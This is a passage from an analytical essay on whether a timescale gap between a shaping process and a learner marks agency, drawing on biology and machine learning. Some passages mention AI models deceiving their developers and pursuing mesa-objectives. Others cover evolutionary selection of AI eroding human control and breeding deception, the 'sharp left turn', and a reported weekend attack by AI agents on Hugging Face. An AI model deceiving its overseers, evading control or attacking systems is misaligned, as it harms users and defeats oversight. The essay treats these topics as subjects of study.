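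The results mostly matched the prediction. Models relied on their weights when the task was stable, and on the context when it changed quickly and the prompts were reliable. The character task shows why slow learning in the weights is useful only if the environment changes even more slowly. At a stability of 0.95 on Ku and colleagues' scale, each label flips about once every 40 training steps. With 128 questions per step spread evenly over the characters, the model is asked about a given character only about three times between flips. At 0.999, a label lasts about 2,000 steps, and the model gets more than 150 questions about that character in that time.

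The sine task is weaker evidence about timescales. Its height and phase follow

z_t = az_{t−1} + (1 − a)u_t,

where a is the stability and u_t is a fresh random value. Raising a makes the wave change more slowly, but it also makes it vary less. In the long run, the standard deviation of z is only 23 per cent of that of u when a is 0.9, and 7 per cent when a is 0.99. A model could therefore do well in a stable environment by storing one average wave, without tracking any slow change. The character task avoids this problem because a label always flips all the way from 0 to 1 or back.

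In one exception to the biological pattern, the models kept using the context when the prompt's labels were always correct, even if the true labels never changed. In biology, plasticity has disadvantages that should make it disappear in a constant environment. Ku and colleagues suggest that a Transformer may need almost no resources to keep using the context, or that memorizing 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile.

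How hard each strategy was to learn also affected which one models used first. In a stable version of the character task, models relied on the context early in training and gradually shifted to their weights. In a moderately stable version of the sine task, they shifted from their weights to the context, because storing one average wave is easier than learning to fit waves from examples. Ku and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made the labels much easier to memorize. The models then relied on their weights first and later switched to the context, even though they still updated their weights once every 128 prompts.

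## What makes one level an agent and another only a selecting process?

A difference in speed or a chain of dependence between a shaping process and the learner it shapes does not show whether either is an agent. Something is an agent if the goals it pursues properly explain its behaviour. Philosophers, computer scientists and theoretical biologists have proposed several tests of agency, which give different results for natural selection, a learning wasp, a training process and a trained model with fixed weights.

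### Organisms and the process that shaped them

Biologists often describe a plant or animal as if it had a strategy for surviving and reproducing. People also describe evolution itself this way, for example as "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst (Veit 2021, *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*). In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that treating organisms as agents is generally justified, but that treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion, according to a review by the philosopher Robert Wilson.

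One reason to call natural selection a selecting process rather than an agent is that it doesn't reliably do what an agent with the goal of fitness would do. Okasha argues that no general theory shows that selection maximizes fitness. In the simple model of the t-haplotype in mice, for example, selection spreads t until two thirds of adults are carriers, which an agent trying to maximize the mice's reproduction would not do. A third of eggs and 60 per cent of successful sperm then carry t, so a fifth of all embryos inherit two copies and die.

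Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes an ant infected by a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to be eaten by a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Because the ant's foraging helps it reproduce while its climbing helps the fluke, a biologist who treated the ant as a fully unified agent would misunderstand its behaviour.

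A healthy wasp meets the condition fairly well, since her readiness to learn helps her find hosts for her eggs. But this makes her an agent only in an "as if" sense. For example, we can say worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive. Okasha accepts this as an explanation of why the behaviour evolved, but thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for the bee to want anything.

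Unity of purpose becomes too easy a condition to meet when we extend it to language models. When training uses one measure of error, every weight changes because of its effect on that measure. But the same is true when a program fits a straight line to data, and nobody would call the line an agent. Unity of purpose is therefore at most a necessary condition. It also concerns what shaped a system, and under Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between base and mesa-objectives, a trained model can pursue a different objective from the one that shaped it.

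The training process is a better candidate for having a goal than natural selection is, because engineers give it a definite score to reduce. But a falling score isn't enough to show that it has a goal. Okasha describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's view that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and compensates for disturbances. Nagel added a further requirement to exclude cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and gradient descent looks a lot like that case.

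Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If a single trait with a different origin destroys unity, hardly any organism qualifies as an agent, because genes within an organism often conflict. If some disunity is acceptable, it is hard to say when we should stop treating the organism as the agent. In one species of fire ant, workers with a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it. Okasha's approach seems to let us say that the variant is eliminating a rival, but Wilson thinks this is unnecessary because we can also explain the killing as something the ants do.

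### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When we take the physical stance instead, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and its construction. Dennett saw no sharp line between having goals and behaving as if one had them, so the test is whether the intentional stance is useful.

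Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two families of models. A "device" model specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs. An "agent" model specifies a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. If both families are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D),

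where G is the average probability that the agent models give to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device models.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. In the agent models, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. In the device models, the probability of each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and on its last move.

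Suppose the triangle makes the same move 20 times in the same situation, and it is the only best move towards one of the balloons. Averaging over all possible mistake rates gives these moves a probability of 1/21. Since the goal could have been any of four balloons, G is about 1/84. Averaging over all the ways a device could divide its choices among four moves gives D = 3!·20!/23! = 1/1,771. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If the observer had considered 400 possible goals, only one of which fitted, G would be 1/8,400 and the odds would be nearly 5 to 1 that it is a device. The answer depends on the observer's assumptions, as Orseau and colleagues intended.

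In the tests, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and more than 250 million to 1 in favour of a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the physical stance is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are equally simple. The intentional stance suits a program that is good at games, and they give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but saying that it wants to win is much shorter than listing its weights.

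Gradient descent is like the stone, because a one-line update rule gives its path through the possible weights, while saying that it wants to reduce the error does not. For natural selection, the simple rule that fitter variants become more common predicts the spread of the t-haplotype, which attributing to it the goal of producing many mice would not. A trained language model is more like AlphaGo's network, since "it is trying to answer the question" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The intentional stance therefore classes the trained language model as agentic and the training process as only selecting, as the timescale proposal's third claim requires.

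It is less clear whether the wasp is an agent, because "she goes to the colour where she found hosts" is about as simple as "she is looking for hosts". Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that Orseau and colleagues' method has trouble with very simple choices, because no goal can shorten a description that is already minimal. A single choice between the yellow and blue ends of a tube is that simple, so we would need to watch the wasp for longer.

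Their other criticism is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could then count as an agent that wants to stop the water. Okasha's example of *Portia* spiders shows a similar risk. These spiders seem to plan the detours they take to reach their prey, but experiments revealed that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see.

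Orseau and colleagues' calculation depends on how long an agent keeps a goal, not on the agent's speed relative to the process that selected it. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent models explained this behaviour much worse than the device models did. The agent models did much better when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally. But if goals could change as often as actions, we could explain almost any behaviour by inventing a new goal for each move. An agent's goals therefore have to change more slowly than the actions they explain.

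The conclusion about language models is an extrapolation because Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether it is possible in principle to separate agents from non-agents.

### Adapting to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

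In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses whether to go left or right. It goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows this should choose left.

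The formal test has two conditions. To show that a system makes a decision D for the sake of an outcome U, we need to find that:

- the rule for choosing D changes when we change what determines U, even if U has no further effects;
- this response disappears if D no longer affects anything.

The first condition separates goals from means. The mouse responds to changes in how slippery the ice is only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is a means and the cheese is the goal. The second condition rules out systems that respond to changes in the world for reasons unrelated to the effects of their actions.

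A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

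Natural selection also passes Kenton and colleagues' test, so on this account a selecting process can itself be an agent, which is the opposite of what the intentional stance implies. If learning stopped helping wasps to reproduce, the gene variants that improve it would lose their advantage, and if those variants had no effects at all, selection could not change their frequencies.

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt in context, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the period we consider. Suppose a network with fixed weights chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns within ten presses which one gives a reward. If a researcher swaps the buttons' rewards for a whole run, the network settles on the other button. If we treat each press after the tenth as a separate choice, its policy has adapted. But if we treat the whole run as one choice, its policy is the same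 with or without the swap, which is to try both buttons and then keep pressing the one that gives a reward.

Retraining raises the same question over a longer period. A new round of training could produce a model that handles the change, but a frozen copy of the old model would behave as before. This is a good reason to treat retraining as adaptation by the training process rather than the model.

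Kenton and colleagues' test requires learning to settle before we measure the policy, so the change in the world must last longer than learning takes. If the buttons' rewards swapped every five presses, the network might never settle and the test would have no clear result. The test doesn't, however, require a gap in speed between two levels.

The wasps adapt within a day, but it is not clear that they meet the second condition. A wasp might approach yellow only because she saw it when she found hosts, and she might do so even if approaching it achieved nothing. Okasha describes similar criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for goal-directed behaviour in animals. An animal must respond to whether the outcome is still worth having and whether its action still produces it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it has learned to dislike is acting from habit. Dickinson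 argues that rats meet both criteria, while Okasha thinks the second is too demanding. Kraaijeveld and colleagues' experiment did not test whether the wasps meet either criterion.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to actor-critic learning. They find that the actor and the critic are separate agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate estimate. In a less detailed model, the pair becomes a single agent that seeks reward. Neither result depends on which component learns faster.

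### Systems that maintain themselves

A tradition in theoretical biology traces an organism's goals to its need to maintain itself. Here timescale is part of the definitions. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, start from a process that turns A into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ if:

- C makes a difference to B at timescale τ;
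- the aspects of C that make this difference are conserved through the process at timescale τ.

Blood vessels, for example, keep their shape while they direct the flow of oxygen, although they grow and change over longer periods. An enzyme speeds up a reaction, changing briefly when it binds to another molecule and returning to its original form when the reaction is complete, and it eventually decays. It is therefore a constraint at the timescale of the whole reaction, but not at much shorter or longer ones.

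By this definition, a wasp's genes constrain how she learns within a day, and a deployed model's weights constrain how it adapts to a prompt. A sloping surface also constrains a ball that rolls down it, so being a constraint isn't enough for agency. Montévil and Mossio also require closure, in which constraints depend on one another so that each helps to maintain the others. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces the relevant aspects of the first, as ribosomes do when they build enzymes. Mossio and Bich (2017) argue that this self-constraint gives an organism purposes, and that other kinds of causal loop don't.

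A wasp's organs have closure because each depends on others to keep it working. A language model lacks this kind of closure. The training program constrains the process that produces the weights, and the weights constrain the model's computations, but the weights don't maintain the training program. Fan and colleagues' model came closer because it edited its own weights, and those weights guided the reasoning that produced the new ones. But the old weights would have survived without any editing, and people supplied the hardware. Natural selection also lacks closure, because it is a process that happens to populations rather than a set of parts that maintain one another.

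*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) adds a requirement about control. Feedback among reactions can keep a cell stable without a separate controller, but the paper reserves "regulation" for second-order control, in which one part of an organism responds to particular changes by adjusting the processes that maintain the organism. The controlling part must be decoupled from those processes, meaning it can vary without simply following them. In some bacteria, for example, a protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose is present. The protein takes no part in digestion, but determines whether the cell makes the enzymes for it.

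A decoupled controller can work at its own speed and need not be slower than the process it controls. Switching on a gene takes much longer than a single digestive reaction, but a wasp's nervous system can change her direction long before her energy reserves change noticeably. In hypergradient descent, the step size also controls how the weights change, but this isn't regulation in Bich and colleagues' sense because the weights don't form a self-maintaining system.

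López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give timescales the largest role. They argue that a living system can't maintain itself all at once, because its constraints act, decay and need replacing over different periods. Suppose an enzyme completes a reaction in a millisecond, lasts 20 hours on average, and is useful to a cell only while at least half the usual amount remains. If the cell stops making the enzyme, it has to resume within about 14 hours (20 × ln 2). The enzyme can be treated as constant during a reaction, but the cell must replace it in time to survive.

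López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its relationship with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

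A wasp meets the first two conditions, and she meets the third if her learned preference for yellow counts as anticipating hosts where she sees yellow. Natural selection doesn't anticipate anything, though it can produce organisms that do. Neither a training process nor a trained model regenerates the constraints it depends on, so both fail the first condition.

### Must an agent produce itself?

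The self-maintenance accounts exclude every current language model, however well it plans, which is a serious objection to using these accounts as a general test of agency. A model could search for plans that achieve an objective, as in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, and deceive its developers, all without making or repairing any of its own parts. Anyone trying to predict its behaviour would have good reason to call it an agent.

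López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that their requirement doesn't depend on what a system is made of. A synthetic system would qualify if it regenerated its own constraints, had standards of success tied to its own survival, and acted in anticipation of future conditions. They exclude conventional machines because people still repair them and set their goals. They allow for intermediate cases such as viruses, which are not autonomous but take part in agent-like processes inside a host. We could describe a language model and the company that runs it in a similar way.

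This shows that the requirement isn't a prejudice in favour of living matter, but it doesn't show that planning depends on self-production. The two sides are probably answering different questions. We may be able to use closure to judge whether a system's goals are its own or its users', but a system can pursue a goal well whoever supplied it.

Some biologists doubt that agency is a useful concept even for organisms. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. DiFrisco also proposed defining levels by the rates of their processes, so someone can accept timescale gaps as boundaries between levels without treating any level as an agent.

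### The verdicts compared

Montévil and Mossio, like López-Díaz and Gershenson, build timescale into their definitions, but they use it to identify what constrains and maintains a system, not to decide which of two nested levels is the agent. None of the accounts counts a process as an agent because it is faster than the process that shaped it, or denies it agency because it is slower. In the table, closure and regulation are requirements for a self-maintaining organism, not complete definitions of agency. Most of the verdicts apply the accounts to cases that the original papers don't discuss.

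| Account | Natural selection | Learning wasp | Training process | Trained model with fixed weights | Role of timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okasha: unity of purpose | No | Yes, in an "as if" sense | Doubtful | Has unity, but this isn't enough | None |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | Device | Borderline | Device | Agent | A goal must outlast single actions |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts to different consequences | Agent | Adapts, but second condition untested | Agent | Depends on the period considered | Learning must settle before the test |
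| Montévil and Mossio: closure | No | Yes | No | No | Part of the definition |
| Bich and colleagues: regulation | No | Yes | No | No | Indirect: the controller can work at its own speed |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson: self-maintenance with anticipation | No | Yes, if her learning counts as anticipation | No | No | Part of the definition |

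## Is a timescale gap necessary or sufficient for an agentic level?

Although no account of agency picks out the agent by its speed, a gap in speed could still be a reliable sign of agency if the two always occurred together. Someone who thinks so might hold any of three theses:

1. A gap in speed is enough to create two levels.
2. A gap in speed is enough to make the faster level an agent.
3. An agentic level can't exist without a gap in speed.

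We can test them with systems that have a gap but no new agent, and with agents that have no gap.

### One training run with two loops

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training one language model in several places at once. Eight workers start from the same weights, and each trains a copy on its own share of the data for 500 steps. An outer optimizer then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses the result, with momentum, to update the shared weights. Every worker restarts from the updated weights, and the cycle repeats 128 times. The trained model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used as much data but combined the workers' results at every step.

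The two loops differ 500-fold in update frequency, but this difference can mean little. If there is only one worker and the outer optimizer adopts its weights, the outer loop just copies those weights every 500 steps, and the worker's weights pass through exactly the same values as in ordinary training. On any account of agency based on what a system does, the copying makes no difference. There is also no gap in timescale, because each copy transfers 500 steps of progress at once.

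With several workers, the gap can change where the shared weights settle. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two workers, one with error 2(θ − 1)² and the other with error (θ + 1)²/2. The total error is lowest at θ = 0.6. If both take gradient steps of size 0.01 and average their weights after every step, the shared weight settles at 0.6. If they average every 50 steps, it settles at 0.38, and if they average every 500, at 0.003. In the last case, each worker nearly reaches its own minimum, at 1 or −1, before the averaging. The outer loop therefore responds only to where the workers settle, as in Tikhonov's theorem, and no longer to how steep their errors are.

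*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise reports that copies drift further apart and perform worse when they take more inner steps. But in Douillard and colleagues' tests, averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. The timescale gap separates two processes here, but it doesn't turn the workers into agents, because each follows the same short update rule whether it takes one step between averages or a thousand.

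Engineers can choose this ratio freely. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) uses 8 inner steps by default, where earlier versions used 30 or 500. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), workers run at different speeds, and a central program combines their results without waiting for those that are slow or have failed. The ratio therefore varies across workers and over time, but nobody would conclude that a hardware fault changes the number of agents.

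A gap in timescale can exist without a gap in update frequency. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two loops of single-worker DiLoCo with a running average that updates at every step. The average still lags behind the weights it follows. On a model with 160 million weights, this method was 8.71 per cent faster than the standard optimizer, measured in training steps, while single-worker DiLoCo was at most 6.32 per cent faster.

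### A slow copy that sets the target

In many reinforcement-learning programs, a network learns to predict long-run reward partly from its own later predictions. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the danger: each update also moves the target, which can run away from the learner. Engineers therefore often keep a second network, the target network. If the main network has weights θ and the target network has weights φ, *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the error as

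(r + γV(s′; φ) − V(s; θ))².

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s) is the predicted value of the current situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the factor that reduces a reward's value for each step of delay. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), some programs copy θ into φ at intervals, while others move φ slightly towards θ at every step.

This arrangement looks like the two levels in the timescale proposal, since a slow component sets the task and a fast one learns to solve it. Suppose a situation repeats forever and gives 1 point each time, with γ = 0.9, so its true value is 10. If both networks start at 0 and the main one settles before each copy, its successive predictions are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Each copy removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 22 copies the prediction is within a point of 10.

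The target network is only an old version of the main network, and it doesn't select among alternatives. The trained program chooses its actions with the main network, so an engineer could delete the target network after training without changing what the program does. If the program is an agent, the timescale gap between the two networks isn't what makes it one. A network can also supply targets without such a gap. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) includes a symmetric method in which both networks learn in the same way, each using the other's predictions as its target.

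### Springs that give way

Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, describe a physical system in which a slow process makes a fast one better at its task. They simulated masses connected by springs. The energy in the springs is

V = Σ ½k(r − l)²,

where r is the distance between two masses, l is the natural length of the spring between them and k is its stiffness. The masses move until they reach an arrangement in which no small movement would lower V. The springs also give way slightly under stress. Each natural length l drifts slowly towards the current distance r, which lowers V too.

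In a system of 15 masses connected by springs, the masses settled in about 10 seconds and the springs changed over about 100. After the system had rested in one arrangement while the springs changed, more than 98 per cent of random starting positions led back to that arrangement, which so far shows only memory.

Buckley and colleagues then simulated 300 masses and repeatedly scattered them. They assumed that the masses settle long before the next disturbance, and that many disturbances arrive in the time the springs take to give way. If a disturbance comes every 100 seconds and the springs take 10,000 seconds to give way, each arrangement moves the springs' natural lengths about 1 per cent of the way towards fitting it, so the springs reflect roughly the last hundred arrangements. If the springs gave way in 10 seconds, they would fit the first arrangement almost perfectly and the system would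 tend to keep returning to it.

When the springs changed slowly, the system began settling into arrangements better than any it had reached before, even when the researchers scored them with the original springs. Over ten runs, the lowest energy it learned to reach was typically 3.4 standard deviations below the original average. The changes in the springs reflected correlations among the arrangements the system had been through, which made other good arrangements easier to reach. This happened without reproduction, a supplied reward, or selection among candidates.

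This is good evidence that a timescale gap can matter to an adaptive process. It does little to show that the fast level is an agent, because each mass only slides to a nearby resting place. In another version, Buckley and colleagues kept some springs perfectly elastic to represent an external problem, and suggested that the yielding springs, which form the *slow* level, could represent an "organism or agent".

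However, the yielding springs would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' test, under which an agent should stop responding to changes in the problem once its response has no effect. If a motor cancelled every force the springs exert on the masses, their lengths would no longer affect anything, but they would still stretch to fit wherever the masses came to rest, and would stretch differently if the problem changed.

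*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* attributes cognition more broadly, placing natural induction on a continuum of cognition. On that view, the springs may have a small amount of cognition compared with brains. But they would have it because they store and generalize from experience, not because of the timescale gap, which Simon's building also has.

A gap in speed is therefore enough to separate two levels only in the modest sense of Tikhonov's theorem, and only when the theorem's other conditions hold. It isn't enough to make a level agentic.

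### Selection inside an animal

So far the selecting process has usually been slower than the life of the agent it shaped. The immune system contains one that is faster than the life of the animal around it. During an infection, B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, gather in the lymph nodes and divide two or three times a day. Their antibody genes mutate about a million times as fast as other genes. Cells whose antibodies bind the invader well receive survival signals, and most of the others die. Daughter cells inherit these antibody differences, so Lewontin's three conditions hold.

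Suppose a better-binding variant starts as one cell for every thousand of its rivals and leaves 1.5 times as many descendants per division as they do. It matches their number after about 17 divisions, or roughly a week, whereas a mouse can live for two years and a human for eighty. If we assumed that the slower level selects and the faster one has goals, we would call the mouse the selecting process and its lymph nodes the agent.

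A defender of the proposal could object that a mouse also acts quickly. It runs from a cat within a second, makes better antibodies over a week or two, and may raise several litters over its life. That is true, but it means the mouse acts on timescales both shorter and longer than that of the selecting process, so no single timescale can separate selection from agency.

A better objection is that this process selects B cells, not mice, and a B cell responds to a signal much faster than selection acts. The example is consistent with the narrower rule that selection takes longer than the quickest responses of the units it selects. But this rule holds whether or not those units have goals, because they must survive and reproduce before selection can change a population.

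### A breeder and a flood

Two processes can also run at the same speed and differ in agency. Imagine two fields of the same grass. In one, a breeder pulls up every plant shorter than 50 centimetres before it flowers. In the other, a yearly flood drowns every plant shorter than 50 centimetres. The standard formula for the change in average height over one generation is

R = h²S,

where S is the difference in average height between the surviving parents and all the plants, and h² is the heritable share of the variation in height. If the survivors are 6 centimetres taller than average and h² is 0.5, the next generation is 3 centimetres taller in both fields. Many biologists would count both as natural selection. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of it.

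Only the breeder has an aim. If short grass began to sell better, she would start pulling up the tall plants, while the flood would go on drowning the short ones. Measuring how fast things change in the two fields would not reveal this difference. Kenton and colleagues would count the adapting population as an agent in both fields, but even on their account, only the breeder's field has a second agent, the breeder herself.

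People can select for traits without intending to. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people intend the result, from unconscious selection, which has no specific goal. For example, farmers who sow the grain they manage to harvest favour plants that hold on to their seeds, whether or not anyone wants that trait.

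The difference between a breeder and a blind environment is central to a recent debate about AI. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels ask when AI systems could evolve by Darwinian selection. In their breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenarios selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

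In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but disagrees with Müller and colleagues about where current systems fall. He compares two of their examples. Tierra is a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and those that do well on programming tests are more likely to become parents of the next version. Müller and colleagues think the second system is moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry thinks it is plainly breeding because people chose the tests.

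Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about openly available models, which many people can copy and modify. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different preferences bred medieval crops, and that breeding by many people is still breeding. The reply is fair where users choose which versions to keep, but it wouldn't cover a program that spread because nobody managed to delete it.

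Neither side bases its distinction on speed. An engineer could run Tierra or the Darwin Gödel Machine a thousand times faster without changing who decides what reproduces. Speed does matter for safety, because faster evolution would leave people less time to notice a problem. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Steels as calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". But this concern is about the speed of evolution relative to human oversight.

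Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction. A timescale ratio would be relatively easy to measure, but it would be a bad threshold because it could be the same in both scenarios.

The two grass fields are a cleaner test of the timescale proposal than these AI scenarios, in which the selection itself usually differs. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, so even a competitive market need not favour selfish ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour, and that testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. If so, the systems may not share their breeder's aims, however carefully she controls the pace of breeding.

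### A robot that changes how it learns

The remaining thesis is that an agentic level requires a timescale gap. Two levels of selection can share a timescale, as in the t-haplotype case, but selection isn't agency. A more direct test is an agent whose behaviour and learning rule change together.

A delivery robot makes regular trips through a building to a charger. It stores an estimate T of how long each corridor takes and always chooses the route with the lowest total. After each crossing, which takes a time t, it updates its estimate:

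T ← T + α(t − T).

It also updates α, the fraction of the error it corrects. If its last two errors for that corridor were in the same direction, it raises α by 10 per cent before using it. If they were in opposite directions, it halves α. This rule is similar to hypergradient descent but cruder.

Suppose the robot expects a corridor to take 20 seconds, but building work now makes it take 40. A detour takes 30 seconds and α starts at 0.1. After the first slow crossing, the estimate is 22 seconds. On the second, α rises by 10 per cent to 0.11 and the estimate rises by 9 per cent to 23.98. After the sixth, the estimate is 31.3 and the robot takes the detour. With α fixed at 0.1, it would have needed seven crossings before taking the detour. The learning rule changes at every crossing, and by the end it is changing by a larger percentage each time than the estimate.

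On Orseau and colleagues' account, an observer who watched long enough should classify the robot as an agent, because "it is heading for the charger" predicts its turns better than a fixed table of responses to corridors. The robot also does well on Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone moved the charger and told the robot, it would change its route, but it would have no reason to do so if its route didn't affect whether it arrived. Montévil and Mossio's closure criterion would exclude the robot because it doesn't rebuild its own parts, but it would still be excluded if α never changed. None of these verdicts depends on a timescale gap between the two updates.

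The robot could be said to have a timescale gap between design and learning, because engineers spent months designing it. This history matters on Okasha's account, where unity of purpose depends on why a system's traits evolved. But his account requires a particular kind of history, which need not be slow. On the other two accounts, a robot with the same parts and responses would be just as much an agent if someone had assembled it in an afternoon.

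### How long must a goal last?

The robot's goal of reaching the charger does stay the same while it learns. This fits a weaker thesis, that a goal can explain behaviour only if it persists throughout that behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' test with a changing goal already supported this thesis.

Suppose the robot has four possible destinations, each in a different direction, and always moves towards its current one. It moves north ten times towards the charger, then east ten times towards the mail room. If the destination has a 5 per cent chance of changing after each move, to any of the other three, the probability of this path is about 1 in 600. If the robot draws a new destination at random before every move, the probability falls to about 1 in 1.1 trillion, the same as if it chose directions at random.

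The robot's destination can change halfway through without contradicting the thesis, because each goal only has to last for the ten moves it explains. The change may have its own explanation, such as a longer-lasting priority to deliver the mail once the battery is full. But a fault in the robot's memory could also have replaced one destination with another. The robot would still have been heading for the mail room afterwards, although no goal would explain the switch.

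Some targets change quickly because a more stable goal requires it. A security robot that always goes to the latest alarm may turn around every few seconds, and its lasting goal of answering alarms explains every turn. This defence of the thesis has a weakness, because we could invent a lasting rule for almost any behaviour. A stone obeys the same law of gravity throughout its fall, but that law isn't the stone's goal. So a goal must persist to explain behaviour, but we need something besides persistence to show that what persists is a goal.

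The thesis doesn't require a wide gap either, because a goal only has to last as long as the behaviour it explains. When someone dodges a ball, the goal and the movement may both last half a second. An observer who saw only that movement might mistake it for a stumble, but the goal still explains it if the person would have moved the other way had the ball come from the other side.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* sets a much higher standard. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are stable across contexts and tied to self-preservation, from the narrow targets of digital systems. He also cites Eric Drexler's point that an AI system may consist of dozens of models that run briefly and leave no lasting, unified entity. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system has lifelong drives. But if forty models each work in turn for a minute on the same plan to repair a program,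 the plan can still explain what they do over the forty minutes. A comment on the essay cites OpenAI's agents, which attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the comment, they worked over a weekend from a succession of short-lived sandboxes.

A goal can stay stable without a slow optimizer maintaining it. The robot's destination can be one entry in its memory, which nothing improves or tests against alternatives. Similarly, a user's instruction can stay in a language model's context through fifty actions while the weights stay fixed. The component that stores the goal doesn't have to be slow either. A computer's main memory loses its charge so quickly that the hardware has to restore it many times a second, yet the stored destination stays the same all day.

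## What can the ratio of fast to slow steps tell us about a trained system?

A wide gap in speed might be a warning sign that a learner inside a system could get far ahead of whatever trained it, though the gap doesn't make the faster process an agent. The AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed a test based on this gap in a dispute about the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a hypothetical event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its motives stop matching what its makers intended. People who expect such an event often point to human evolution. Selection improved brains slowly, but humans then went from stone tools to moon landings in very little evolutionary time. They also invented contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection had favored.

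### A billion steps to one

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) explains the human case by what happens to learning when an animal dies. Evolution takes one step per generation, while each brain takes very many learning steps. In most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so only the evolutionary step carries over. Human culture lets some of the learning carry over too.

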